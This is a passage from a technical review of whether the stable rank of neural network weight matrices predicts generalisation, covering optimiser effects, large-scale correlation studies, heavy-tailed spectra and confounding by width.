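These limits are informative at realistic depths, unlike the mini-batch limit, and they don't depend on width. Their weakness is that they assume training finds the smallest possible weights. Weight decay favours small weights but doesn't guarantee the smallest. In two-class problems with the logistic loss, idealised training with infinitely small steps approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights, but that point may not be the true minimum.

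Timor and colleagues also prove that training does not always produce low rank. They consider a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons, no weight decay, and two training examples at an angle of more than 90 degrees. A solution with a rank-one first layer exists, but idealised training from small weights never converges to it. In their simulation, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and the stable ranks in all 79 stayed well above 1.

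Another group of theorems covers data that a network can separate perfectly. With the logistic loss, a network can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights, so the weights grow without limit and the starting weights become negligible in proportion. This has the same effect as decay. The assumptions are narrow, as summaries by Galanti and colleagues and Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori show:

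| Network | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers only, one output | A flat boundary separates the two classes; infinitely small steps | Every layer approaches rank one |
| ReLU network with several linear layers at the top | The same, and training succeeds | The top linear layers approach rank one |
| One hidden layer with ReLU or leaky ReLU | Two classes; conditions on the angles between inputs; infinitely small steps | Rank or stable rank of the hidden layer is at most about two |

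These results all concern networks with a single output. A ten-class classifier usually has to carry several independent numbers through its layers, so training is unlikely to reduce its weight matrices to rank one.

### How the optimiser changes the outcome

The arguments so far depend on updates following the gradient, whose singular values are usually very unequal. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead takes a running average of recent gradients and makes all its singular values close to 1, while keeping its singular directions. If the average has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step has a stable rank of 1.01, compared with about 3 for a Muon step.

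Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, divides each entry of the averaged gradient by that entry's typical size. This makes the entries more equal in size, but not the singular values. If the gradient has rank one and no zero entries, Adam's first step is a matrix whose entries differ only in sign, which also has rank one. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes AdamW as building a matrix from many low-rank steps, while Muon produces a full-rank matrix in one step.

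That paper also tested which part of Muon's procedure matters, using a version that evens out only some of the update's singular values. Limiting the largest ones kept the spectrum of the weights flat. This makes sense for stable rank, because its denominator is the square of the weight matrix's largest singular value. A Muon step of size η can raise any singular value of the weights by at most about η, so the largest can't grow far beyond the others.

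However, a flat update doesn't always flatten the weights. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on which directions the data leave free to change. Its counterexample starts from singular values 3, 1 and 1, which give a stable rank of 1.22. Adding 0.5 to each raises the stable rank to 1.37, but subtracting 0.5 from each lowers it to 1.08.

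In practice, weight matrices trained with Muon usually have more even singular values. Beneventano and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps, once with Muon and once with AdamW. In one group of attention weights, the effective rank was 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. The entropy of the singular values was higher with Muon in every type of attention matrix at every checkpoint. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) averaged over ten runs and also found more even singular values with Muon, from the start of training.

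Those two comparisons used effective rank and related measures, which can change differently from stable rank. But Beneventano and colleagues also tracked stable rank in smaller models. It collapsed when they trained on a text by Shakespeare with AdamW, but not when they used Muon. It did not collapse with either optimiser on CIFAR-10 images. The choice of optimiser also affected the query and key matrices of the attention-only transformers discussed earlier.

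The reasons for using Muon have little to do with the stable rank of the weights. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, show that a Muon-type step is guaranteed to lower the training loss more than an ordinary gradient step if the gradient's singular values are spread out enough compared with the stable rank of the layer's *inputs*. They find that this often holds in language models. Muon can therefore help a network fit the data faster and leave it with a higher stable rank as a side effect.

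### Stable rank as a record of the recipe

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, give an example in which the usual expectation fails. They trained three kinds of network to recognise 3D objects from sets of points. With Muon, stable rank was higher in most layers of all three, and so was test accuracy, averaged over four runs:

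| Network | Test accuracy with Adam | Test accuracy with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% |

Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the higher stable rank caused the improvement. They chose the step size and weight decay separately for each optimiser, so the training recipes may differ in these settings as well as in the optimiser.

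Galanti and colleagues found the opposite association when they varied the batch size. Among ResNet-18 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. Low rank can therefore accompany either higher or lower test accuracy, depending on which training setting varies.

Such differences alone can produce a convincing correlation. Suppose we train ten networks with each of two recipes, and every network from the first has both a lower stable rank and a smaller generalisation gap than every network from the second. Of the 190 pairs of networks, 100 compare networks from different recipes, and all of these count as agreement. If stable rank is unrelated to the gap within each recipe and the other 90 pairs cancel out, Kendall's tau is still 100/190, or about 0.53. If the recipe with the lower stable rank has the larger gap instead,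 tau is −0.53.

Here, a measure with a tau of 0.53 would only identify the training recipe, which anyone who trained the networks already knows, so it would be less useful than it looks. Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights avoids this problem, but stable rank or the generalisation gap may then vary so little that any correlation is hard to detect.

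## How well does stable rank predict when many similar networks are compared?

In the largest test, on more than 2,000 small image classifiers, the sum of the layers' stable ranks was no better than chance at ranking networks by generalisation gap. It predicted the effects of learning rate, weight decay and batch size fairly well but got the effect of depth almost exactly backwards. Some researchers treat a higher stable rank as better, but they measure a different quantity, and some of their results are for test accuracy instead of the gap.

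### Comparing thousands of networks

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) with three values each. Depth, for example, was two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers. The others were width, batch size, learning rate (the step size), weight decay, optimiser and dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step.

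Training stopped when the loss on the training images reached 0.01, by which point most networks classified more than 99% of them correctly. Without a common stopping point, some networks would have fitted the training images better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

Jiang and colleagues then computed Kendall's tau between each measure and the gap. They point out that a measure can get a high tau for a trivial reason. One that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36 in their experiment. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, which changes one hyperparameter at a time:

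1. Take three networks that differ only in, say, learning rate, and compute tau for those three.
2. Average the result over all 729 such groups.
3. Do the same for the other six hyperparameters, and average the seven results.

The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11. Because Ψ holds all but one setting fixed, it excludes most comparisons. Each network differs in exactly one setting from only 14 of the other 2,186. Someone choosing between two downloaded networks would usually find that they differ in several settings at once, and only the overall tau includes such comparisons.

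### The scores for stable rank

The table gives scores for the sum of stable ranks when one hyperparameter varies. A positive score means a lower sum went with a smaller gap. The last column shows how well the gap was predicted by a rule of thumb that doesn't use the weights, such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap" or "a deeper network gives a smaller gap".

| What varies | Sum of stable ranks | Rule of thumb |
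|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.665 | 0.735 |
| Batch size | 0.563 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.351 | 0.969 |
| Optimiser | 0.326 | −0.055 |
| Width | −0.053 | 0.171 |
| Depth | −0.898 | 0.909 |

The middle column averages to a Ψ of 0.243, but the overall tau is −0.008. Randomness in training hardly affects these numbers. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the means were 0.259 and −0.009, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.002.

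For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps with random noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a Ψ of 0.256, about the same as stable rank, but the overall tau was still 0.438.

The measure probably fails on depth largely because it adds up the stable ranks of the layers. Networks with two blocks have 7 convolutional layers and those with eight have 25, counting the final one in each. The sum therefore rises with depth unless the average stable rank falls by a factor of 3.6. In this experiment deeper networks had smaller gaps, so a measure that rises with depth ranks them in the wrong order. The number of weights, which also rises with depth, scored −0.909.

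Correcting for depth can reverse such a result. The product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms scored −0.909 on depth. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the product with the geometric mean multiplied by the number of layers, the score rose to 0.913 and the overall tau rose from −0.297 to 0.418. The same correction might not help stable rank as much, but its score of −0.898 is at least partly due to summing over layers.

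Stable rank averages 0.433 across the six scores other than the one for depth. Only one measure in the study does better, a form of sharpness that averages 0.465. It is based on the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10%.

| Measure | Learning rate | Depth | Ψ | Overall tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
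| Frobenius norms, corrected for depth | 0.538 | 0.913 | 0.378 | 0.418 |
| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Sum of stable ranks | 0.744 | −0.898 | 0.243 | −0.008 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.174 | 0.330 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Number of weights | 0 | −0.909 | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Spectral bound | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | −0.722 | −0.909 | −0.482 | −0.559 |

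The path norm is calculated by squaring every weight, feeding an input of all ones through the resulting network and adding up the outputs. One divided by the squared margin was a weak predictor. The study lists the measure's overall tau as 0.124 in one table and −0.124 in another, so the direction of the correlation is unclear.

The spectral bound in the table combines the product of the squared spectral norms with the sum of stable ranks and the margin. When the learning rate changes, the networks with smaller gaps have larger spectral norms but lower stable ranks, so the two factors have scores of −0.722 and 0.744 respectively. The bound changes in the same direction as the spectral norms. Stable rank therefore predicts the gap much better on its own than as part of the bound that led researchers to study it.

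The study also measured convolutional layers inconsistently, taking the Frobenius norm from the kernel's weights but the spectral norm from the full map. This mismatch can produce stable ranks below 1. It affects only about a third of the terms in the sum, because two of the three layers in each block have 1 × 1 kernels, for which the kernel and the full map have the same spectral norm. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the failure on depth, but it could have changed the smaller scores.

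### Does stable rank add anything to the training settings?

When only the learning rate varies, stable rank scores 0.744 and the learning rate scores 0.733. Stable rank may therefore indicate little here beyond which learning rate was used, and Ψ cannot rule this out.

Jiang and colleagues tried to address this with a test based on mutual information. For two networks chosen at random, it measures how much knowing which one has the higher stable rank reduces the uncertainty about which one has the larger gap. The result ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and doesn't depend on whether a higher stable rank goes with a larger or a smaller gap. They repeated the calculation with one or two hyperparameters of both networks already known, and used the lowest result as the measure's score.

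The sum of stable ranks had its lowest score, 0.0000, when none of the hyperparameters were known, as one would expect from an overall tau near zero. The score rose to 0.078 once the depths of both networks were known. The lowest score was 0.054 for the sharpness measure and 0.0001 for random numbers.

One measure in the same test divides the depth-corrected Frobenius norms by the depth-corrected spectral norms, which should equal the geometric mean of the layers' stable ranks. It scored 0.030 with no hyperparameters known, equivalent to a tau of about 0.2 or −0.2, but only 0.006 once the learning rates were known. The geometric mean therefore seems to predict generalisation better than the sum does across the whole family, but mainly because it reflects the learning rate.

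Even this test can't show that stable rank affects the gap, because it accounts for at most two hyperparameters at a time, and the other five can still produce a correlation. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as only a small step towards finding causes.

### Judging a measure by its worst case

A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory of why networks generalise should work under every change of settings, not just on average. A tau of *t* means that the measure orders a share (1 − *t*)/2 of the pairs wrongly. Stable rank's Ψ of 0.243 therefore corresponds to an average error rate of 38%, somewhat better than guessing, but the rate is 13% for changes in learning rate and 95% for changes in depth.

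The study trained 10,000 networks of a similar design on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. It varied the depth, width, learning rate, dataset and number of training images, with ten random starts for each combination. It then took pairs of combinations that differ in one setting and compared every network from one with every network from the other. For each pair of combinations, it recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong network to have the larger generalisation gap. A measure's score is its highest error rate on any such pair.

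All 24 measures, including stable rank, had the worst possible score of 100%, which means that each had at least one change of settings where it was wrong for every random start. This standard is very strict. The study made 1.6 million comparisons, 100 for each change of settings, so a measure could be right about thousands of changes and still score 100%. Stable rank is therefore not a universal predictor, but this result does not show that it is worse than the other measures.

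When the study looked at each kind of change separately, every measure still failed completely for some change in depth. Many measures did better on SVHN alone, where some, such as the path norm, predicted the effect of depth without error. Another measure's failures with changing depth came mostly from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

The choice of settings probably worked against stable rank. In the earlier study, stable rank predicted best when learning rate, batch size or weight decay varied. Of these three, the later study varied only learning rate, and its networks had no weight decay.

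Comparing networks trained on different numbers of images, on the other hand, is a weak test of stable rank. The study divides the sum of stable ranks by the number of training images and takes the square root. If the number of images doubles, the result falls unless the sum at least doubles. More images usually mean a smaller generalisation gap, so the measure would usually get these comparisons right even if stable rank never changed.

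The study also found that many comparisons are unreliable. A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of each network's generalisation gap, so when two networks have nearly equal gaps, which one appears larger depends partly on chance. After the study excluded these close pairs, only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths remained. Jiang and colleagues had not excluded close pairs, so their score of −0.053 for width may mostly reflect noise.

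Both studies tested small convolutional networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) or data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Most image classifiers now use one or both, so this evidence is historical.

### Why some researchers prefer a higher stable rank

Hosseini and colleagues prefer a *high* stable rank, which makes sense because they remove noise from each matrix before measuring its stable rank and then divide the result by the matrix's smaller dimension.

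The earlier 512 × 512 Gaussian matrix, with a largest singular value of about 2, has an ordinary stable rank of 128. If training adds three directions, each with a singular value of 3, the ordinary stable rank falls to about 49. Noise removal leaves nothing of the initial matrix but leaves three roughly equal singular values in the trained one, so the cleaned score rises from 0 to about 3/512. If training adds only one such direction, the ordinary stable rank falls to 47, almost the same value as with three, but the cleaned score is 1/512.

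The cleaned score reflects how many directions a layer has learned, and Hosseini and colleagues regard more learned directions as a sign that the layer passes on more information. Ordinary stable rank in a partly trained network mostly reflects how far the strongest direction stands out from the initial noise. One score can rise while the other falls during the same training run, so a positive result for one doesn't count against the other.

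Hosseini and colleagues combine the cleaned stable rank with a version of the condition number, which compares the smallest remaining singular value with the largest:

quality = arctan(*s*/κ), where κ = 1 − (smallest remaining singular value)/(largest)

Here *s* is the cleaned stable rank. A high *s* or a low κ raises the score. If only one learned direction remains after noise removal, the smallest and largest singular values are equal, so κ is 0 and the formula, taken literally, gives the layer the maximum score, even though *s* is as low as it can be without being zero. So a high correlation between this score and generalisation can't be credited to stable rank alone.

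The group tested the score on NATS-Bench, a public collection of trained image classifiers that researchers use to compare methods for choosing a network's design. One part has 32,768 networks that differ in their number of channels at five places. Another has 15,625 networks that differ in their type of layer at six places, with options such as convolution, averaging or no operation. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* computed rank correlations for the combined quality score, effective rank, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm.

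When the networks differed only in their numbers of channels, several measures reached correlations of 0.9 or more with test accuracy and with the generalisation gap. When the types of layers varied, no correlation exceeded 0.5, and many measures that had done well did badly. Removing noise did not consistently help in either case.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Adding channels makes the weight matrices larger and usually makes the network more accurate, so a measure that grows with the matrix could correlate well with accuracy while reflecting little more than size.

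The same study then trained 6,720 networks that differed less in size. Each of a network's five blocks had either 40 or 48 channels, and the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and dataset also varied. Effective rank and the combined quality score correlated best with test accuracy and with the generalisation gap. Removing noise weakened the correlations, which undercuts the case for doing so, at least as a way to predict generalisation.

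Among the networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, those with a higher effective rank tended to have both higher test accuracy and a larger gap. Test accuracy levelled off at high effective ranks but the gap kept growing, which suggests that the networks were fitting their training images better without improving on new ones. Each network trained for 70 passes through augmented data, so their training errors could differ, whereas Jiang and colleagues had made the training losses nearly equal.

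This may explain some of the disagreement about whether high or low rank is better. A higher rank could accompany both a better fit to the training data and a larger generalisation gap. People would then prefer a higher rank if they care about accuracy, but not if they study the gap. The evidence for this is limited, since effective rank and stable rank can behave differently.

*Towards Robust and Automatic Hyper-Parameter Tunning* (Tuli, Hosseini and Plataniotis, 2021) applies the idea to a related problem, choosing a learning rate without a validation set. The method trains a network for five passes at each of several learning rates, counts the layers in which nothing remains after noise removal, and finds the learning rate beyond which this count stops falling quickly. For a 34-layer network trained with Adam on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, test accuracy was 68.7%,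 compared with 63.8% at the optimiser's recommended learning rate. With another optimiser the method made almost no difference. These results don't test whether the value of the stable rank predicts generalisation, because the count only measures whether each layer has learned anything that stands out from noise.

### Newer measures and a test of fragility

More recent work has looked for low rank in a different matrix. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, study the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. It has one row and one column for every weight in the network. Where *h* is the curvature along one of its main directions and λ is the strength of weight decay, they define

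soft rank = sum over all directions of *h*/(*h* + λ)

The soft rank counts a direction as almost 1 if its curvature is far above λ and as almost 0 if its curvature is far below λ. With λ = 0.01 and curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the soft rank is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5.

Shoham and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected gap in the loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. A soft rank of 500 with 50,000 examples would mean a gap of about 0.01. The main condition is that the network is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a class a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. The Hessian then equals the Fisher information matrix, which is computed from first derivatives of the loss, so both matrices have the same soft rank.

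Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are often overconfident. Their generalisation gap also depends on a second factor, which compares the size of a network's mistakes with its stated uncertainty. Shoham and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate this factor from an overfitted network's training data. The soft rank is easier to estimate, and in their experiments it gave more robust estimates of the gap than the baselines did.

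Soft rank depends on the data as well as the weights, so it differs from the stable rank of a weight matrix. A layer could have a very low stable rank while the loss curves sharply in thousands of directions. Soft rank's success supports the broad idea that networks with fewer effective directions generalise better, but it doesn't directly support stable rank as a predictor.

Zhang and Louis (2025) did include stable rank in *Position*. They argue that many measures are fragile, because small changes to the training recipe alter them greatly while test error hardly changes. Their clearest example is the path norm, one of the better measures in the 2019 study. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on different amounts of data from Fashion-MNIST. The path norm started at around 100,000 with SGD but was around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate, even though the test errors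 were similar.

Stable rank was much less fragile than this. When Zhang and Louis followed ResNet-50 through training, changing the optimiser shifted stable rank only slightly. They suggest that the optimiser changes how a matrix spreads its strength over different directions, even when the predictions are about equally good. This agrees with the evidence that Muon and Adam produce weight matrices with different stable ranks.

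One of their tests cannot affect stable rank, because stable rank doesn't depend on a matrix's scale. In a network whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of its weights, they show how to change the learning rate and weight decay during training so that the weights grow enormously while every prediction stays the same. Measures based on the size of the weights then grow without any change in test error.

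A measure can also respond too little to differences between datasets. One of the PAC-Bayes measures had an overall tau of 0.293 in the 2019 study, and changing the optimiser affects it less than it affects the path norm. Yet Zhang and Louis found that it gave almost identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They therefore recommend checking whether a measure stays stable when the training recipe changes slightly, rises on harder data, and stops changing once the network has fitted its training set.

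### Predictors trained on many statistics

Another approach is to train a second model to predict a network's accuracy from statistics of its weights. Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues showed in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) that this works well for small convolutional networks.

This doesn't mean that any particular statistic is a good measure by itself. The model is trained on many networks and their test accuracies, so it can learn how much each statistic matters, in which direction, and in combination with which others. In the 2019 study, for instance, the sum of stable ranks gave no information about the gap when used alone but some when the depths were known. A trained model could use it only to compare networks of similar depth. The model could also learn to identify a learning rate or an optimiser from its effects on the weights, and predict the accuracy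 that usually goes with it.

A predictor of this kind also depends on the networks used to train it. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* notes that such models gain accuracy but work less well on other datasets and architectures. To find out whether stable rank improves the predictions, one would have to train the predictor with and without it and compare the results on networks trained with new recipes.

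## Does the prediction hold across sizes and architectures?

Stable rank is a poor guide when networks differ in width, because wider weight matrices have higher stable ranks whether or not the network generalises better. This is probably why, in a 2026 experiment on fully connected networks, those with higher stable rank had higher test accuracy. There are indirect signs that, among networks of the same depth, those with lower stable rank are more accurate, as expected.

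### Heavy tails and alpha

Martin and Mahoney read the falling stable rank in their CIFAR-10 network as an early sign of self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that discourages overfitting, such as weight decay. Self-regularisation means that ordinary training has a similar effect on the weight matrices without any such device. They treat a trained matrix as random noise plus a signal learned from the data, and describe how the squared singular values change as the signal grows:

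1. **Random-like.** The values follow the distribution expected of a random matrix, which has a sharp upper edge.
2. **Bleeding-out.** A few values slip just past the edge.
3. **Bulk and spikes.** A few values stand well clear of the rest.
4. **Bulk decay.** The edge blurs as more values move beyond it.
5. **Heavy-tailed.** The values spread over a wide range, and no boundary separates signal from noise.
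6. **Rank collapse.** One or a few huge values dominate and many others are close to zero.

Their example of the third phase is a 2,450 × 500 matrix from LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s. The random part ends near 3.5 and the largest spike is near 25. These figures imply a stable rank of roughly 35, compared with 237 for an untrained matrix of that shape.

In a small version of AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved the fully connected layers from the first phase to the fifth, and test accuracy rose. Extreme weight decay could produce the sixth phase, which is a sign of too much regularisation. So even in this theory, the lowest stable rank does not give the best generalisation.

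Stable rank can't distinguish a few unusually large singular values from a heavy tail, since both can give the same ratio of norms. Martin and Mahoney therefore fit a power law to the tail, in which the density of squared singular values near *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). A heavier tail has a smaller α, and the theory predicts that networks with smaller α generalise better, down to an α of about 2. For the three fully connected layers of the full AlexNet, α was 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02.

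Alpha and stable rank are related, but they change differently with width. If all the squared singular values followed the power law, the *k*-th largest would be about *k*^(−1/(α−1)) times the largest, and the sum of these ratios would be the stable rank.

| Square matrix | Stable rank, width 512 | Stable rank, width 2,048 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha of 2 | 6.8 | 8.2 | × 1.2 |
| Alpha of 3 | 44 | 89 | × 2.0 |
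| Alpha of 4 | 95 | 241 | × 2.5 |
| Untrained | 128 | 512 | × 4.0 |

These numbers are illustrative, since real fits cover only the tail, but they show that two networks can have the same alpha in every layer while the wider one has twice the stable rank.

### Published image and language models

Martin and colleagues tested four scores of this kind on hundreds of published networks, using test accuracies that others had reported. Two are the average logarithms of the squared Frobenius and spectral norms. The third, "alpha-hat", multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its squared spectral norm and averages the results, so it combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale. The fourth is closely related to alpha-hat.

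The table gives Kendall's tau for several series of ImageNet classifiers. A positive value means that classifiers with lower scores tended to have lower test error.

| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Alpha-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNet | 12 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| VGG | 12 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
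| SqueezeNext | 6 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 0.73 |

Across the study's 27 combinations of series and dataset, alpha-hat ranked the networks better than the spectral norm did in 16, worse in 8 and equally well in 3. Some series have only four networks, which is too few for a reliable ranking. Martin and colleagues removed two networks as outliers and left out one series because it showed no trend with the norms. These exclusions make the scores look somewhat better than they are.

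The four scores don't include stable rank. Its average logarithm is the difference between the first two, but we can't infer how well that difference correlates with accuracy from how well each norm does separately.

The figures for OpenAI's early language models are more informative, because the study gives the average logarithms themselves. The spectral figures must be for the squared norm, since multiplying them by alpha roughly reproduces alpha-hat. The Frobenius figures must then be for the unsquared norm, because otherwise the Frobenius norm would be smaller than the spectral norm, which is impossible. On that reading, the geometric mean of the layers' stable ranks is as follows.

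| Model | Width | Stable rank | Stable rank / width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 768 | 36 | 0.047 |
| GPT2-small | 768 | 35 | 0.045 |
| GPT2-medium | 1,024 | 38 | 0.037 |
| GPT2-large | 1,280 | 51 | 0.040 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,600 | 63 | 0.039 |

Within the GPT2 family, the larger and better models have higher stable ranks. Dividing stable rank by width gives almost the same value for the three largest models, so most of the rise reflects the size of the matrices.

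GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers and the same width, but Martin and colleagues describe GPT as poorly trained, on deficient data. The two models' stable ranks are nearly the same, so stable rank would not have identified the weaker model. Alpha distinguished them better, since many of GPT's layers had unusually large alphas, some as high as 12, while GPT2-small had none above 6. All four of the study's main scores wrongly rated GPT as the better model because some of its layers had abnormally small norms.

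Yang and colleagues tested stable rank itself on 360 Transformers that they trained to translate German into English. They varied the amount of training data (160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs), the learning rate (eight values), and either the width (five values from 256 to 1,024) or the depth (five values from 4 to 8 layers). They measured quality by the BLEU score, which compares a model's translation with a human one.

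Most of the scores based on the shape of the spectrum did well when only width varied, but stable rank was one of two exceptions. Yang and colleagues attribute its failure to matrix size, because wider models tend to have a higher stable rank regardless of quality. For example, increasing the width of an untrained, random square matrix from 256 to 1,024 raises its stable rank from 64 to 256.

They found the same problem in pretrained models from eight families, including BERT, GPT2 and T5. In this test, a score succeeded if it was lower for the larger models in a family, on the assumption that larger models are better. Stable rank tends to rise with size, so it was bound to do poorly. However, no score had a particularly strong rank correlation. On a set of 24 small BERT models, one of the heavy-tail scores ranked the widths correctly but ranked the depths in reverse order.

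### When pooling reverses a trend

A trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose three narrow networks have stable ranks of 20, 25 and 30 and test accuracies of 82%, 81% and 80%, while three wide ones have stable ranks of 60, 70 and 80 and accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%. Within each width, lower stable rank goes with higher accuracy, so tau is −1. For all six networks together, tau is +0.2, because the network with the higher stable rank is more accurate in the nine pairs that mix widths and less accurate in the six pairs that do not.

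Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in networks from the 2020 contest on predicting generalisation. They examined about 150 image classifiers, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on SVHN. Depth was the same within each group, while settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay varied. For the SVHN groups, Kendall's tau between each score and test accuracy was:

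| Layers in the group's networks | Alpha | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| 10 (first group) | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 (second group) | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.84 |

In every group, the more accurate networks tended to have smaller alphas, as the theory predicts, but the trend reversed when Martin and Mahoney plotted all the SVHN networks together. The spectral norm rose with accuracy within the groups, contrary to what generalisation bounds suggest, but fell with accuracy in the pooled data. The pooled data alone would therefore have appeared to support the bounds on the spectral norm and contradict the heavy-tail theory on alpha.

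They conclude that measures of scale, such as the spectral norm, capture large changes in architecture, while measures of shape, such as alpha, capture differences in training settings. Alpha-hat combines the two, and it did not reverse on the SVHN networks. But in five of the six CIFAR-10 groups, alpha-hat had almost no correlation with accuracy (tau between −0.06 and 0.10).

The same tables give indirect evidence about stable rank. If more accurate networks have smaller Frobenius norms and larger spectral norms, they should have lower stable ranks. The correlations fit this pattern in all four SVHN groups and four of the six CIFAR-10 groups. In the other two, both norms rise with accuracy, so stable rank could rise or fall. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that lower stable rank goes with higher test accuracy among networks of the same depth. Some correlations are close to zero, and the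 first group of ten-layer networks contains only six networks. Batch size also varied within nine of the ten groups and weight decay within five, and both can change stable rank and accuracy independently.

### Forty-four fully connected networks

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, report correlations for stable rank itself. They were mainly interested in membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a particular record was in a network's training set. The strongest attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many similar networks for comparison, 64 in this case. Preen and Smith wanted to know whether a score that takes little computation to calculate from the weights could show which networks are vulnerable.

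They trained 44 fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 rows with 180 numerical features and ten classes. The networks came in 11 shapes, ranging from one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to eight layers of 512 or 1,024. They trained each shape with two learning rates (0.001 and 0.01), with and without a weight decay of 0.0005. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 32, without dropout or normalisation.

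The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1.

| Quantities compared | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank and test accuracy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Stable rank and generalisation gap | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Generalisation gap and training accuracy | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Generalisation gap and test accuracy | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Stable rank and success of the attack | 0.87 | 0.60 |
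| Generalisation gap and success of the attack | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Networks with higher stable ranks had higher test accuracy on both datasets, which is the opposite of what is usually expected. On CIFAR-10 they also had larger generalisation gaps, and *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* found the same combination for effective rank. Here too, some networks fitted their training data better than others, and those tended to have larger gaps. On Volkert, the correlation between stable rank and the gap was 0.16, which is small enough to be chance.

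Stable rank predicted the attack's overall success better than the generalisation gap did on CIFAR-10, but slightly worse on Volkert. On both datasets, the two together predicted it better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, the gap accounted for 43% of the variation in success, the logarithm of stable rank for 68%, and both together for 82%. On Volkert, the figures were 38%, 32% and 62%. When the attacker could mistake only one non-member in a thousand for a member, stable rank was of little use on CIFAR-10, where its correlation with success was 0.02. On Volkert, the correlation was −0.44.

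Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank is mainly a proxy for a network's capacity here, since larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks. Their regressions did not include width or the number of weights, so they can't separate stable rank from size.

### How much of this is width?

The random-matrix formula from earlier gives the stable rank each of these networks had before training. The table shows this stable rank averaged over layers for some of the shapes. The average excludes the ten-class output layer, which WeightWatcher skips by default.

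| Hidden layers × width | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 144 | 121 |
| 8 × 1,024 | 275 | 235 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 334 | 173 |
| 4 × 2,048 | 539 | 411 |
| 1 × 4,096 | 882 | 123 |
| 4 × 4,096 | 989 | 799 |

Across all 11 shapes, the average stable rank of the untrained CIFAR-10 networks ranges from 144 to 989, and every network has a higher average than every narrower one. Ranking the networks by stable rank before training therefore amounts to ranking them by width.

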